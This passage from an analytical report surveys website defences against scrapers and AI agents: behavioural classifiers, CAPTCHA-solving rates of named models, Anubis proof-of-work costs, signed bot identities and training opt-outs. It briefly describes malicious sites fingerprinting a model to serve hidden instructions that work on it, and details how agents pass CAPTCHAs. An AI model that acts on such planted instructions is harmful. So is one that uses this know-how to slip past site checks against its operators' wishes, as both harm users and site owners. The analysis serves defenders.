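The harness affected the classifier's performance most. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, so it recognises a particular combination of model and harness. Random delays between actions also reduced its scores sharply, but retraining on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss. Retraining took about three seconds, though a site would first need labelled examples of the new combination.

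The classifier was less reliable with models missing from its training data. The researchers measured how well it could separate sessions by an unfamiliar model from those by models it knew, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most results were above 0.6, and the best was 0.84. Seed 2.0 Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was missing, the classifier scored below chance on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers did not include any human visitors, so all these results apply only if the site has already distinguished agents from people.

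A site could use this information to admit some models and refuse others. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned about the risk to people who use agents. A malicious site that recognised the model could choose hidden instructions known to work on it, or serve pages that make it generate a lot of text at its user's expense. Other visitors would see the normal page, so the attack would be hard to notice.

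Recording behaviour also creates a privacy risk for people who browse for themselves. Kang and colleagues cite a study of more than 150,000 users that found they lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. A site that stores detailed behaviour to catch bots may therefore be able to recognise returning visitors who have deleted their cookies.

### Scrapers that never type

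Behaviour checks work best on pages where visitors have to interact, such as forms and checkouts. A scraper that only copies pages may not do this. The three conventional crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested did not run JavaScript, so the script that records behaviour collected no data from them. A site can recognise such crawlers by their handshakes and headers instead.

A scraper that runs a real browser is harder to detect. It can open a page, copy the contents and leave without a click or a keystroke. The site could treat the lack of input as suspicious, but a person who reads the top of an article and closes the tab also produces very little. The combined classifier in the study by Wang and colleagues took 60 seconds to reach its best accuracy. A scraper that opened one page a second would have 60 pages by then, and would have given the classifier almost nothing to measure.

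Kang and colleagues suggest that a site first show visitors a page without sensitive content, and identify them there before they reach the protected material. This could work for an account area or a large database. On a news site, it would add an extra step for every reader arriving from a search engine. Behaviour checks are therefore better suited to protecting logins, carts and forms than to stopping bulk copying of public articles.

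### Visitors who use assistive technology

Some behaviour that exposes an agent is also normal for disabled people. Someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no pointer path. Dictation software may insert a whole phrase at once, which can resemble pasting. Screen reader users can go from heading to heading, so the page may move in jumps. A person who types with an on-screen keyboard or a single switch may have key timings unlike any in a detector's training data.

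It is not known how often behaviour checks make such mistakes. Wang et al. do not discuss assistive technology, and neither Kang et al. nor Choudhary et al. report separate results for people who use it. Choudhary et al. used human recordings that contained only mouse activity, with no typing or scrolling, and a classifier trained on such data has no example of a person who browses without a mouse.

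Small studies can easily miss these visitors. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 56 people has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Even with one or two of them, a study could not reliably estimate the group's error rate.

Before using a behaviour check to refuse visitors, a site could test it with people who use different kinds of assistive technology and report the error rate for each group. It could also avoid blocking anyone on behaviour alone, and let flagged visitors continue by logging in or confirming an email address. If the only alternative is a CAPTCHA, a wrongly flagged person may face a puzzle that is difficult to see, hear or operate.

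## CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work puzzles

If a site can't tell whether a visitor is human, it can require the visitor to solve a puzzle before it serves the page. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") sets a task that is easy for people and supposed to be hard for machines, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. It stops working when machines learn the task. A proof-of-work puzzle requires a calculation that any computer can do. One calculation takes a reader's computer very little work, but a scraper that has to repeat it for every page could run up a large bill. This doesn't deter scraping if computing is so cheap that the bill doesn't matter.

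### Visible puzzles and invisible scores

*Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, and that 94% of those show visual puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA is by far the most common. Version 2 shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When the visitor clicks it, Google weighs the browser's characteristics, cookies and history. Visitors it trusts get through with the click alone, and the others have to select pictures. Version 3 shows the visitor nothing and gives the site a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). The site's owner decides what score is high enough, and visitors who score too low may then get a picture puzzle.

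Invisible scoring is closer to the fingerprint and behaviour checks than to a puzzle, because it tests how much the visitor resembles a known person. It therefore favours people with a long record at Google. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's tests, browsers with no history and no Google account consistently got picture puzzles. But an agent working in its owner's browser may benefit from the owner's good record and get no puzzle.

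### How machines caught up

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which the text-recognition software of the time could not read. According to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), neural networks then learned to read the letters better than people could, so designers switched to photographs of everyday objects. When machines learned to recognise those too, designers added small logic games, such as rotating an object until it faces the right way.

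In 2016, Sivakorn and other researchers built a system that solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, taking 19 seconds for each. By 2025, another group had an agent based on GPT-4o that solved 60.7% of puzzles of 26 kinds, at 2.4 cents per puzzle. Its success rate was lower, but it could attempt many kinds of puzzle that it had not been built for. People still solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*, a test of 20 kinds of puzzle published in May 2025, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, fell far short.

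For some of these puzzles, people's lead over AI models lasted less than a year. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal. Leading models also solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a row. The researchers think such puzzles are easy for AI agents because they can split them into short steps and check each one.

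Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in June. They began with each puzzle on a clean page, then added distracting content around it, and then made five of the kinds harder. In a separate test with eight of the kinds, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags also fitted the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. The table gives the success rates of the five strongest models:

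| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Four of the five models copied out distorted text without error. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and the best model succeeded 55.5% of the time. Checking how the models reached their answers had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88% on the same eight kinds of puzzle when only the answer counted. This suggests that a CAPTCHA should record how the visitor reaches the answer, as some commercial ones already do. But the main results include no human scores, so they don't show how many people this check would turn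 away. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

#### A test on live reCAPTCHA

Sivakorn and Gottlieb published the most recent results in September 2026. They built an automatic solver from free image-recognition models, ran it on an ordinary laptop, and tested it on 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions, some of them on real login pages. The solver passed 92.6% of the sessions. Successful sessions took a median of 57 seconds and three puzzles. Most failed sessions reached the researchers' limit of 20 puzzles.

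The solver was much less accurate on single puzzles. On a stored collection, it perfectly solved 58% of puzzles made of separate pictures and 43.5% of those that cut one photograph into squares. It did better in live sessions partly because reCAPTCHA accepts some imperfect answers and lets visitors try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one success is enough, the chance of passing within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 43.5% per attempt, five attempts give a 94% chance. Real sessions are less simple because reCAPTCHA may require several correct answers from a visitor it flags as suspicious.

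Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failed sessions to this continuing distrust. Recognition errors probably contributed too. Only 0.5% of sessions failed when every puzzle used separate pictures, but 12–14% failed when at least half the puzzles used a single photograph.

They also gave stored puzzles to a general AI assistant running Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 95.5% of those with separate pictures and 50.5% of those with a single photograph, taking an average of 38 and 84 seconds respectively. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes, so in a small live trial the assistant often ran out of time even though its answers were correct, a problem that faster models would remove.

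### Puzzles designed to defeat agents

Liu and colleagues also designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around tasks that agents do badly, such as following an object that is visible only while it moves, counting holes in a shape, or dragging pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of them and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Agents with the most thorough reasoning settings took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. More reasoning hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% of the puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest.

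The gap between people and agents is partly due to how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. GPT-5.2's scores on each type are all multiples of 20%, which suggests the model tried only five puzzles of each. Every model in the study is also now out of date.

Training can also close such a gap quickly. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that extra training raised an open model's success rate from about 30% to over 80% on seven kinds of puzzle. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of training more than a lasting limit. Liu and colleagues' software can generate unlimited new puzzles for 25 of their puzzle types, which prevents memorising the answers, but a model can still be trained on the task.

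Even a puzzle that agents rarely solve needs a cap on attempts. If a site gave each visitor a puzzle of a random kind and allowed 20 tries, an agent with a 5.9% success rate would get through about 70% of the time. With three tries, it would get through about 17% of the time. But a strict cap also locks out more people who make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be harder on disabled visitors. Many of the new puzzles depend on seeing depth, shadow or motion, so a site would need another way in for people who can't see these.

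### How Anubis uses proof of work

Proof of work is convenient for visitors because the browser does the calculation and they do not have to see or do anything. The idea comes from Hashcash, a 1990s scheme in which the sender's computer did a small calculation for each email, so that sending spam in bulk would take a lot of computing power.

Anubis, the best-known version for websites, is free software by the programmer Xe Iaso. *Anubis (software)*, an encyclopedia article, dates the program's first release to 19 January 2025 and says that Iaso wrote it after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's code server. Its main users are open-source projects and sites that host code. Crawling these sites puts a heavy load on their servers, because a page showing who last changed each line of a file can take a lot of work to generate.

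Anubis intercepts requests to a site and sends the visitor's browser a piece of text. The browser adds a number to the text and computes the hash of the result, trying one number after another until the hash begins with *d* zeros. Anubis writes hashes in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, so each try has a 1 in 16^*d* chance of succeeding, and the browser needs 16^*d* tries on average, or 65,536 when *d* is 4. Anubis can check the answer by computing a single hash. It then gives the browser a signed token, stored as a cookie, which by default admits the visitor for a week.

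Each extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder. The table shows the average time to solve it on a small cloud machine that computes about 2.1 million hashes a second, and on a device 100 times slower. The last column gives the cost of solving a million puzzles if a processor core costs one cent an hour.

| Zeros required | Average tries | Small cloud machine | Device 100 times slower | Price of a million puzzles |
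|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | $0.09 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 seconds | 50 seconds | $1.39 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | $22 |

These are averages, and luck matters. About one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of tries.

Besides the calculation, Anubis has always relied on scrapers lacking the features of a modern browser. Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common AI scrapers fail because they cannot run JavaScript at all, and that most of those that can run it lack the modern features Anubis requires. Anubis lets through any scraper that solves the puzzle, because by then it is "functionally a browser". Iaso was unhappy that the first version also shut out people who turn off JavaScript, use text-only browsers or own machines too old for a current browser.

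### Ormandy's objection

In an August 2025 post titled *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy argued that the tool reverses the logic of a CAPTCHA by admitting visitors who solve a problem that is trivial for computers and impossible for people. He came across it when it blocked him from reading the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive without a desktop browser.

Ormandy estimated what a scraper would pay to access every site that used Anubis. He approximated the number of sites by the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, where users can mark software they like. Each site required about 65,536 hashes a week. A machine from Google's free tier computed about 2.1 million hashes a second, so it could get tokens for all the sites in about six minutes. He estimated the weekly cost at approximately nothing, and thought it would stay below a cent a month until several million sites had installed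 Anubis.

The number of stars is a rough estimate of the number of sites, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. Ormandy also assumed that a scraper needs only one token per site. If it discarded its cookies and solved a new puzzle for each page, a million pages would still cost only a few cents at the default setting, as the table shows. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter estimated that a scraper that keeps its token would pay around a millionth of a cent per page.

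Making a proof-of-work puzzle harder mostly hurts people, because a company with a data centre would hardly notice the change. The developers of Haiku, a free operating system, lowered the difficulty to 4 after users with weak computers complained about the wait, according to their forum thread *Fighting bad bots*. A kernel.org administrator, monsieuricon, wrote that at difficulty 6 the site became usable only to "extremely patient people".

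### Relief for a time

Ormandy's arithmetic is sound, but it covers only scrapers whose operators have set them up to solve the puzzle, which many had not done in 2025. A commenter in *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?*, a discussion of Ormandy's post, said much crawling code was too basic to get past the challenge page, and thought many AI companies would struggle to add a solver. The commenter also pointed out that Anubis was still rare enough for operators to skip the sites that used it.

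Defenders in the Hacker News discussion also argued that if a scraper keeps its token while changing its network address, the site can count requests by token and slow the scraper down. If the scraper discards the token, it has to solve another puzzle. Solving the puzzles costs little money, but the extra waiting and the need for a working browser both slow a bulk crawl.

In November, Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, told fellow users of a mathematical proof tool that Anubis was easy to install and lowered the load on attacked servers "a lot". He did not consider it a proper solution, and he expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them. Jonathan Corbet, in *ai bot traffic*, had avoided installing such a tool at Linux Weekly News for the same reason. He reasoned that people who run scrapers on other people's computers have little reason to care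 about using more processor time.

These are operators' impressions, and few operators give traffic figures from before and after they installed Anubis. Their accounts agree well enough to show that Anubis stopped many scrapers in 2025, but they don't show what share it stopped.

#### Codeberg, August 2025

Codeberg, a nonprofit code-hosting site, had already been fighting heavy crawling. In an earlier post, it described blocking several large address ranges while it adjusted its rate limits. In mid-August 2025, in a statement that the forum user Pro reposted in *Codeberg*, it announced that crawlers could now solve Anubis challenges and were slowing the site severely. Many people took this to mean that the method no longer worked.

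Codeberg's own configuration caused part of the problem. The site had a list of address ranges to block, but applied it only to the parts of the site that Anubis did not cover. Crawlers from the listed ranges therefore reached the pages behind Anubis by solving its puzzle. According to Codeberg, the crawling stopped once it fixed the configuration.

The case confirms that some large crawlers could pass the puzzle by August 2025. An ordinary blocklist could still stop them because they came from known networks, but it would have been much less effective against requests relayed through home internet connections. Iaso, who maintained Anubis alongside a full-time job, learned of the problem from Hacker News and treated it as a security issue.

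### Anubis and its rivals since then

Anubis now relies less on giving everyone the same puzzle. Version 1.20.0, which its maker Techaro released in 2025, adds up the suspicious signs for each visitor. It lets the least suspicious visitors in without a test, gives others a light check and saves the hash puzzle for more suspicious ones. OSnews' *Anubis, tool to stop “AI” crawler abuse, gains non-JavaScript option* reports that the light check works without JavaScript, so people who turn JavaScript off are no longer shut out automatically.

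The software also relies more on address lists. The release that followed the Codeberg case blocks Huawei's cloud network by default, according to NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates. A 2026 test version blocks one company's AI crawlers by name and published address, and allows the Portuguese web archive.

The hash puzzle is changing too. In June 2026, Iaso described in *I hate compilers* work on other kinds of calculation, with a slower fallback for browsers that cannot run the new code. In September, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would offer a memory-hard puzzle, which needs a lot of memory for every try. Graphics processors can compute huge numbers of simple hashes at once, but lose much of that advantage when each hash needs its own memory.

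It is uncertain how much the memory-hard puzzle will help, and no reports have yet appeared of how it performs on busy sites. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion had argued a year earlier that scrapers were solving the puzzles on ordinary processors, as readers' browsers do, because the calculation took too little computation to be worth speeding up. If so, removing the graphics processor's advantage changes little for now. But the new puzzle does let administrators raise the difficulty without giving a further advantage to operators with special hardware.

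Some projects have chosen other defences. Andy (2025) told a Debian mailing list that SourceHut, another code-hosting site, evaluated Anubis but picked go-away, which does not depend on JavaScript puzzles. The administrators of the Haskell programming language moved their code server behind Cloudflare in September 2025, after reports that Anubis was breaking some pages (Ben, 2025). SJTUG, the developer of a similar tool called Cerberus, makes visitors solve a new puzzle every few requests, so each token gives access to far fewer pages. In Jeff's *Can't reach dev.gnupg.org*, a mailing-list exchange from January 2026, an administrator of the encryption project GnuPG explains that it had to block large ranges of networks because its development site could not handle the load.

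### What a puzzle still buys

Sivakorn and Gottlieb suggest that visual CAPTCHAs may have reached the end of their useful life, and they are probably right, at least about using CAPTCHAs to prove that a person is present. A correct answer shows only that someone or something recognised the pictures. A proof-of-work token shows even less, since the computer does the work without a person's involvement. A site that must confirm a human is present, for example to count votes, should not rely on either.

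A puzzle is still useful to site owners who mainly want to reduce scraping. It stops plain HTTP programs unless their operators add a solver or switch to a real browser, which costs more per page.

The puzzle-solving time per page also depends on how many pages the site allows for each clearance cookie. Suppose a scraper needs 57 seconds to pass a CAPTCHA, the median in the live reCAPTCHA test. A million pages then require about 16 hours of puzzle-solving if each pass allows 1,000 pages, or 33 days if each pass allows 20. An operator can shorten this by running many browsers at once, but has to pay for all of them. A human reader who opens 15 pages solves one puzzle under either limit.

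## Signed identities, allowlists and paid access

Fingerprints, behaviour checks and puzzles all try to catch automated visitors, and a good enough imitation of a human gets past each of them. A site can also ask the bots it welcomes to prove their identity, admit those on its allowlist, and treat any other visitor that looks automated with suspicion.

Signed identities help a site separate welcome bots from the rest. They do not expose scrapers disguised as people, whose operators have no reason to identify themselves. Suppose a shop's checks flag 1,000 automated visits a day, 900 by customers' shopping agents and 100 by scrapers. If the shop blocks them all, it turns away nine agent visits for every scraper visit. If the agents in 800 of those visits can prove who runs them, the shop can admit them and block the other 200 visits, half of which are by scrapers.

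### How a bot signs a request

Web Bot Auth is the best-developed proposal for such proof. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) explain why bots need better proof than a user agent or a network address. A user agent is easy to copy, and an address often reveals little about who is using it because many operators rent machines from the same cloud companies.

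Under Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on a web domain it controls. The bot uses the private key to sign chosen parts of each request, which must include the site it is contacting, the time of signing and an expiry time. It sends the signature in the request's headers, with a list of the signed parts and the address of the public key.

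The site fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later requests and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes, and a signature made for one site fails at another. The site then admits the bot, slows it down, charges it or refuses it, according to its own policy. Many sites leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, which can fetch each key once for all its customers.

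Anyone who copies a request whose signature covers only the site's name can reuse that signature on any page of the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare advises about a minute because it does not check whether a signature has been used before. Operators can also sign the path of the page, which limits a copied signature to that page. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the public key from its domain and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy.

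A valid signature shows only that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a certain address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether it has permission. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at another. Sites therefore still need a list of the operators they trust, and a new operator has no record to justify adding it.

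Signatures identify the company behind an agent but not the person using it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents that act for millions of people while site operators see only the intermediary. If one customer misuses a shared agent, an operator may have to either tolerate the abuse or refuse everyone who uses that agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a partial remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets operators act against a single account.

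That remedy creates a privacy risk. If every site received the same code for a person, the sites could compare records and follow that person around the web. Giving each site a different code would prevent this. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what the push to identify agents means for the people they act for. She wrote it after a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

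### Who signs in late 2026

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the IETF adopted a draft of it. Cloudflare published the idea in May 2025 and was accepting signatures by July. The IETF approved a working group that October, and the group's charter set April 2026 as the date for submitting the technical specifications. According to Rijo, the group formally adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, and its details may change.

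OpenAI signs the requests that ChatGPT's agent makes. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent. It calls the scheme experimental and tells sites to keep checking network addresses by default. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents. All customers share one key, so the signature identifies Amazon's service but not the customer. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent payments on the same signing method.

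Around 12 October, Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent and its indexing crawler without announcing the change. DataDome noticed and found that few requests carried a signature, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

A missing signature is weak evidence that a bot is an impostor, because many genuine requests from Google's and Meta's agents are unsigned. A site that refused all unsigned bots would turn those requests away. Sites still rely heavily on lists of IP addresses to identify bots, which is probably why many of them admitted Anthropic's real fetcher but refused Chen and colleagues' imitation of it.

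Signing also suits agents that run in the cloud better than those that run on people's own computers. A company can guard a private key on its servers, but if it put the same key in software on a million laptops, someone would probably extract it.

### Tokens that vouch without naming

Some welcome visitors have good reasons not to identify themselves. A reader may not want a news site to record every article they open, and a journalist may not want to tell a company that its website is under investigation. Anonymous tokens let a trusted party, called the issuer, vouch for a visitor without revealing the visitor's identity.

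One method uses a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s. In the simplest version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original value, with all arithmetic done modulo *N*. The visitor's device picks a random token *t* and a random mask *r*, and sends the issuer *t* × *r*^*e*. After checking the device, the issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, *t*^*d* × *r*. The device divides by *r* to get *t*^*d*, the issuer's signature on the token.

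The device can now give *t* and the signature *t*^*d* to a website, which raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *t*. The website learns that the issuer approved the visitor but not who the visitor is. Because the issuer never saw *t*, it cannot tell from the token which device used it, even if it and the website later share their records.

Tokens can also enforce a rate limit. If the issuer gives each device 100 tokens a day and a site requires one per page, copying a million pages in a day takes 10,000 approved devices, however often their network addresses change. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early draft from July, proposes a system with the same aims for bots. It would let a site tell wanted from unwanted traffic, and cap the wanted traffic, without tying any request to a particular sender.

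Since 2022, Apple has used anonymous tokens to spare owners of iPhones and Macs some CAPTCHAs. Apple vouches for the device, but this does not prove that a person is using it, so an agent running on its owner's Mac could use the same tokens to avoid CAPTCHAs.

#### Who decides which visitors count

Critics fear that these systems will let a few companies decide who may use the web. A website has to choose whose tokens it accepts, and most would probably choose a handful of large issuers. Someone with an unusual browser or a home-built computer might then find that no issuer will vouch for them. Google met this objection in 2023 when it proposed letting websites check that a visitor's browser and device were genuine, and it dropped the plan within months.

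Lists of approved bots raise the same problem. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) criticises the IETF's work on the grounds that automated access should be open. In its charter, the working group acknowledges the risk of concentration and commits to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks".

Anyone with a domain can publish a key, so Web Bot Auth itself gives no company a veto. The power to exclude bots lies with whoever keeps the allowlists. Cloudflare, whose network covers a large part of the web, requires operators to register their keys before it treats their bots as verified. According to PPC Land, it has called the loss of trusted status on its network "a deterrent with teeth". This gives Cloudflare useful leverage over abusive crawlers, but a small search engine that it misjudged would face the same pressure and have little power to resist it.

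### Blocking by default

Most sites used to admit any bot they had not specifically refused, but some large publishers now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reported in June that Reuters and Time do this. With an allowlist, a publisher does not have to find and name every new crawler, but it still has to detect those that pose as human readers.

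On 15 September, Cloudflare extended default blocking to many smaller sites. It now blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise, but still allows search crawlers. Cloudflare reasons that owners who advertise on a page want people, not programs, to see it. The rule applies to new domains and, as Lacsina reports in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, to existing customers on the free plan who had not set their own preferences.

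Defaults matter because few site owners change them, as the low uptake of Cloudflare's earlier option to block AI bots suggests. The new rule applies even to owners who would never have looked for the setting, though it also means Cloudflare makes the choice for them.

When a crawler serves several purposes, Cloudflare applies the strictest rule set for any of them. Fox warns that site owners who block AI training therefore also stop Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot from crawling their sites for search. Owners who want to refuse training but stay in search results need a different setting, which only adds a request to robots.txt.

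Some shops, airlines and banks have also blocked browsing agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report by The Verge that Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets for users. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Users have reported that agents stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, although neither company had confirmed a block.

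A bank can easily justify refusing agents, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could move a customer's money. Other companies appear to be bargaining over terms. Yelp admits agents whose makers pay for its data. After Amazon blocked Muse, Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites. Signed requests would help enforce such agreements by letting a site recognise the agents it has agreed to admit.

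### A shared refusal of AI training

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse AI training by all four companies. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification. Site owners write an ordinary group of rules but put a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, where they would normally name a crawler. They can refuse training on the whole site and still permit it for one section, such as a press kit.

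Owners who already refuse every crawler still have to add the new entry, because a rule addressed to all bots never counts as a training preference under the draft (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

The companies have promised different things, as *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) shows:

| Company | When it will follow the entry | What differs |
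|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Offers a separate control for using pages in AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also keeps the site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler controls as well |
| Anthropic | No date given; work had begun by 30 October | – |

Like any rule in robots.txt, the entry is only a request. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the scheme a "voluntary effort", and Meta has not committed to it. A site also cannot see whether its pages ended up in a training set, so it has no direct way to check that a company kept its promise. Fox adds that a refusal affects only future training, not models already trained on the text.

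Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the specification has no official standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. She thinks it may become the usual method anyway because the largest search and AI companies support it. Most of the largest American and European model developers have also signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to follow machine-readable preferences. The entry therefore doesn't rely on goodwill alone, although the code is voluntary.

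A more serious objection from publishers' representatives is that the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using public collections such as Common Crawl. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the opt-out entry "window dressing" for this reason (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). A developer could keep its own crawler away from a site and still train on the site's pages, which would also preserve the market for disguised scraping.

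Abu-Fadel also reports that, over 30 days, the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That small share still amounts to about 1.5 million fetches of the file, or nearly 1,000 per site each day, so the crawlers had plenty of opportunity to learn the rules. The figure does not measure whether they followed them.

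### Giving scrapers less reason to scrape

A site can also offer automated visitors a cheaper or more reliable way to get its content. A bulk download saves work for both sides because a developer fetches one large file instead of requesting millions of pages. But bots kept scraping Wikimedia's text even though the foundation already offered it in bulk. Downloads also become outdated, so they suit training better than answering questions about today's news.

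An API, an interface for programs, returns current data in a fixed format. A shopping agent could request one product's price without loading pictures, scripts and advertisements. The site can require a key for each customer and limit requests by key, so it doesn't have to guess which IP addresses belong to the same customer. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened its network of storefronts to AI agents. Yelp sells access through its licensing programme.

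Pay-per-crawl lets sites charge crawlers for access to ordinary pages. When a crawler requests a page, the site can reply with HTTP code 402 ("payment required") and serve the page once the crawler's operator agrees to pay. The site has to identify the crawler reliably to know whom to charge. Cloudflare opened a private test of the system on 1 July 2025, the same day it added signatures to its programme for verified bots.

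The price a site can charge scrapers for access depends on how much it would cost them to take the pages in disguise. Solving a CAPTCHA cost an AI agent 2.4 cents in 2025. At that rate, a site that allowed 20 pages per solved puzzle would add $1,200 to the cost of scraping a million pages, while one that allowed 1,000 pages per puzzle would add only $24. The scraper's operator also pays for browsers and home connections, and risks a lawsuit, but a site with weak bot controls still cannot charge much to an operator who is willing to hide. Better detection could therefore raise what honest buyers will pay.

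Cloudflare has not published how many crawlers pay or how much publishers earn. PPC Land reports that a year after the test began, Cloudflare moved from charging for each crawl towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. The new method may reflect a page's value better, since a crawler can fetch a page that nobody asks about. But a site can't check this use in its own logs, as it can with crawls, because only the AI company can see which pages its answers used.

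A login wall makes scraping harder but doesn't reduce the motive to scrape. It lets a site set limits per account and requires each visitor to accept terms that the site may be able to enforce in court. Because it also stops casual readers and search crawlers, it makes sense for a specialised database, but much less for a newspaper that depends on search traffic or an encyclopedia meant to be open to everyone.

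### What refusal costs

Refusing AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's human readership. Rutgers and Wharton researchers found a 7% fall in weekly traffic at news publishers that refused them. According to PPC Land, the fall also appeared among a panel of people whose browsing is recorded, so it was not just a drop in bot visits.

A likely explanation is that AI services send fewer people to sites they cannot read. However, this may be incomplete, because PPC Land also cites an analysis which found that blocking does not reliably stop AI services from citing a site. Some publishers may block when they already expect to lose readers, which would make the effect look larger. The result concerns news publishers, and a shop or a software project could fare differently.

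For a publisher with a million visits a week, a 7% fall means 70,000 fewer visits. At $20 per thousand visits, that is a loss of $1,400 a week, or about $73,000 a year. A large publisher might recover its loss through a licensing deal. A small publisher that no AI company approaches would receive no such payment, and might do better to block only the crawlers that overload its server.

Blocking crawlers also harms archives and the researchers who use them. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news media, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked refuse Common Crawl's bot, more than refuse ByteDance's Bytespider (38.5%) or OpenAI's GPTBot (about 38%). Publishers have reason to refuse it because AI developers train on Common Crawl's archive. But each refusal leaves a gap in the archive, which researchers also use to study the web. One study, for example,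 searched it for pages meant to poison AI training.

Small search engines can lose pages through rules aimed at other crawlers. Fox points out that blocking Googlebot also blocks Brave, a smaller search engine that Claude uses to search the web. Allowlists are even harder on new search engines, which cannot build a good index until sites admit them. Sites have little reason to admit a new search engine before it sends them readers.

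Some sites make exceptions by hand, and a test version of Anubis lets in the Portuguese web archive. Signed requests could make this easier, because a university or library can publish a key at almost no cost. But each site would still have to decide whether to trust that key, so a survey of 10,000 sites could need 10,000 decisions. Signing would not help a researcher checking whether a shop charges some customers more than others, because a shop that can recognise the researcher's requests can respond with a different price.

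## Layered defences tested together

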